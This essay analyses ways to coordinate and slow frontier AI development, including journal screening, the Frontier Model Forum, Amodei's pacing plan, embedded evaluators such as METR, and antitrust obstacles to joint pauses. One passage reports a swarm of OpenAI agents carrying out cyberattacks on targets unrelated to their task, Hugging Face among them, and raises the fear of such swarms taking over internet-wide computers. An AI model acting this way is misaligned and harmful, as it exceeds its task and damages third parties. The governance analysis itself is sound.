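Two papers led to the journals' agreement of 2003. One described a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and the other described the construction of poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that if a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. Each journal decided how to weigh harm against benefit and faced no penalty for ignoring the agreement.

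The hardest test of journal screening came in late 2011, when *Science* and *Nature* each had a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. The journals waited while officials and scientists debated, and flu researchers suspended such experiments for about a year. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers appeared within months. Screening gave people outside the laboratories time to discuss the risk, but it did not keep the methods secret.

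The horsepox case showed that an author refused by one journal can try another. If ten journals each have an 80% chance of refusing a harmful paper, there is an 89% chance that at least one would accept it. Editors could lower that chance by warning one another about papers they had refused on security grounds, though the warnings would have to describe the danger without passing on the harmful information.

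### Advice, publication rules and the Frontier Model Forum

AI has several looser arrangements for consultation. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, warns newcomers that a well-meant project can set a field back, for instance by crowding out a better project or damaging the field's reputation. It recommends consulting experienced people first, avoiding actions that are hard to reverse, and holding back if many well-informed people object.

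Nobody has to follow this advice, and nobody checks who does. It has the most effect when the adviser also controls money, because a founder who needs a grant can't easily ignore the person who awards it. But newcomers tend to ask the same few well-known people, so one adviser's blind spot can stop many projects.

Publication rules in AI mostly require authors to discuss risks and seldom require them to withhold anything. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors how their work might affect society, and its reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review. Even when a paper is rejected, it is often already public, because many AI researchers post their papers online before review.

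The companies consult each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate them, and worrying new capabilities. Such an agreement could have helped OpenAI with GPT-2, when it struggled to learn how far other groups had got.

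Outsiders can't see what the members tell one another, and the Forum has announced no penalty for withholding information. Nothing in its public description requires a company to delay a model after learning of a danger. Neither xAI nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek belonged to the Forum when the members signed. The arrangement is robust in that one member can't stop the others from exchanging warnings, but this is mainly because it requires little of its members.

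### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei asks for much more in his September 2026 plan, which would change how fast companies build AI. He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to develop its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

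He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

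Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei describes this step in his November essay as American coordination with China on safety, alongside continued export controls.

Evaluators matter to the later steps because companies won't slow down on trust alone. An evaluator with access to several companies could confirm, without passing secrets between them, that each was keeping its promise.

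### What the evaluators may see and publish

Within a week, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

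On 15 October, Anthropic began giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets that standard more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses use AI and so has more reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

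Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. It can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive details, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR used its right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on them.

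Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic. METR's openness about the removals suggests it will publish things its host may not like. But METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the company's staff, many will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they will depend on those backers. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop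 Enron's fraud.

His point about penalties is his strongest. Suppose breaking a safety promise is worth $10 billion to a company, even if someone finds out afterwards. If evaluators have a 50% chance of noticing, it would take a fine above $20 billion to deter a company that cares only about money. If they notice 90% of the time, a fine of just over $11 billion is enough. Without a fine, better detection helps only if customers, staff or rivals react to the news.

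If a company breaks its promise, rivals that find out might well stop keeping theirs. That threat may discourage cheating, but carrying it out restarts the race. Anthropic also invited the evaluators voluntarily and has no legal duty to keep them.

### How the other companies responded

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the idea of a slowdown within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

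The non-binding White House accord recommends outside evaluators, board oversight, internal controls on dangerous capabilities, and a dedicated team to run those controls. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that their representatives are to meet regularly to develop common standards. These meetings may be the accord's main contribution, if they lead to something more demanding.

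OpenAI made a much larger sacrifice when it paused training of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman revealed on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that they also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. They proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

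OpenAI disclosed the pause about two months late, so the pause could not have encouraged others to join at the time unless the company told them privately. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI gave something up for safety or paused when it was convenient anyway. Embedded evaluators could have announced the pause when it began and explained what had stopped.

Governments have made less progress in consulting each other. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.

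### From voluntary steps to a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make much of his plan compulsory. Developers would have to assess the risks of every new frontier model, even one for internal use, and accept outside tests and embedded evaluators. The government could block a release or even a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Unlike the voluntary plan, the law would give officials a way to deal with a company that refused.

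Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Lifland estimates the delays these waits would produce, assuming that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

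| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A waiting period may delay dangerous capabilities by less than its full length, because the company can keep doing research with its previous model. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's decision to put off its next large training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

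Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. Lifland is less critical and values the experiment partly as practice. A company that has tried a short wait will know more about how to define one, including which models it covers and what staff may still do with them.

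The two men also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is probably easier to check, since inspectors can count chips, whereas experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. But a cap would also slow developers with excellent safeguards.

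A national law can't bind other countries, and Lifland doubts that America's lead over China is long enough to make AI safe without an international agreement. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* finds such a coalition too narrow. It recommends a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Including these countries would be fairer and would close some gaps, but it would also add governments that could hold up an agreement.

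### Why competition law may forbid a slowdown

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

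Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if an agreement were meant to reduce catastrophic risks to people who are not customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

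The legal risk depends on how companies organise a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests four versions of a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Version | Why other developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
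| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | The law demands it | Largely disappears |

The features that make a pause credible also make it look like an illegal agreement. Firm promises, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a court establish what the companies had agreed. A company that slows down on its own is fairly safe legally, but it has no assurance that anyone will follow.

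On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, so if they proved losses of $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion.

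The complaint relies on public statements, not leaked documents. Stan explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It cites Amodei's statement that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the law as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Whatever a court decides, the case may discourage companies from asking openly for permission. It could also deter conditional pauses, since a public promise to stop if others do might look like another offer.

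Antitrust law could impede more than slowdowns. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage joint safety tests and information sharing, even where these are clearly beneficial. The Frontier Model Forum and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models show that the law has not prevented all cooperation, but nobody knows how many projects lawyers stopped at an early stage.

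### Is the exemption a ruse?

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

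The suspicion of collusion is reasonable even if every executive is sincere. Companies that slow down together save money on computing without losing customers to one another, and the current leaders stay ahead. A subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement could have trouble telling a genuine safety agreement from a cartel.

But a motive for abuse doesn't prove that the companies intend it, and the terms of an exemption would matter more than their intentions. The exemption could cover only specified dangers, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, expire after a year, and require companies to give regulators a record of every meeting. A company that wanted only safety would lose little by accepting those limits.

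Most of the competition experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in official guidance. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One panellist warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting officials trade off competition against other goals at all, arguing that they lack both the authority and the expertise.

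Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but perhaps not for a firm agreement to stop training, since private customers and individual states can sue even if federal officials don't. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy, but he also thinks this solution is the least likely in the near term.

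Such a law would partly answer Karpf's more basic objection, that companies should not decide the pace at all. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they get in the company's way. Karpf endorses Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei's November proposals move towards Karpf's position by giving the final decision to a public agency. Karpf's worry that the industry will shape the rules still applies, because Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, wrote the outline.

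Waiting for a government to act also has a downside, because if companies are not allowed to agree on a pace of development and no official sets one, the fastest developer sets it.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can anyone check compliance? | What happens to those who refuse? | Can one member defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA pause and Asilomar | Leading biologists | Informally, in a small field | Disapproval, and from 1976 loss of NIH funding | Yes, by running the experiments |
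| Journal screening | Journals that choose to | Only for papers they publish | Nothing | Yes, by publishing |
| Advice to founders | Anyone who asks | No | Nothing, unless the adviser controls money | Yes, by going ahead |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies in 2025 | Not from outside | No known penalty | No, but each can withhold what it knows |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Partly, if auditors publish their findings | Nothing in law | No, but each can ignore it |
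| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and those it invites | Yes, though the public sees only part | Other companies are free to refuse | Yes, Anthropic can end it |
| Joint slowdown | Developers in democracies | Only with evaluators in each company | Others may resume racing | Yes, by speeding up |
| Amodei's proposed law | Every frontier developer it covers | Yes, through official tests and evaluators | The government can block their models | No, but developers abroad are free to continue |
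| Global agreement | Governments, including rivals | Not reliably yet | Depends on the treaty | Yes, if a major power stays out |

In the arrangements with real penalties, someone controls something the members need. The NIH could withdraw money, and under Amodei's law an agency could withhold permission. Frontier developers also need chips, data centres and insurance, so suppliers could in principle refuse to serve a company that rejects independent inspection. But suppliers profit from the race, and an agreement among them to refuse might also raise antitrust problems.

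Designers can also make an agreement less fragile by letting it survive a violation. The joint pause among five developers, each 90% likely to comply, had only a 59% chance of holding because a single violation ended it. If it continued as long as at least four complied, the chance would be 92%. The four would have to accept that the fifth was gaining on them, so they would need either a comfortable lead or a government willing to stop the fifth.
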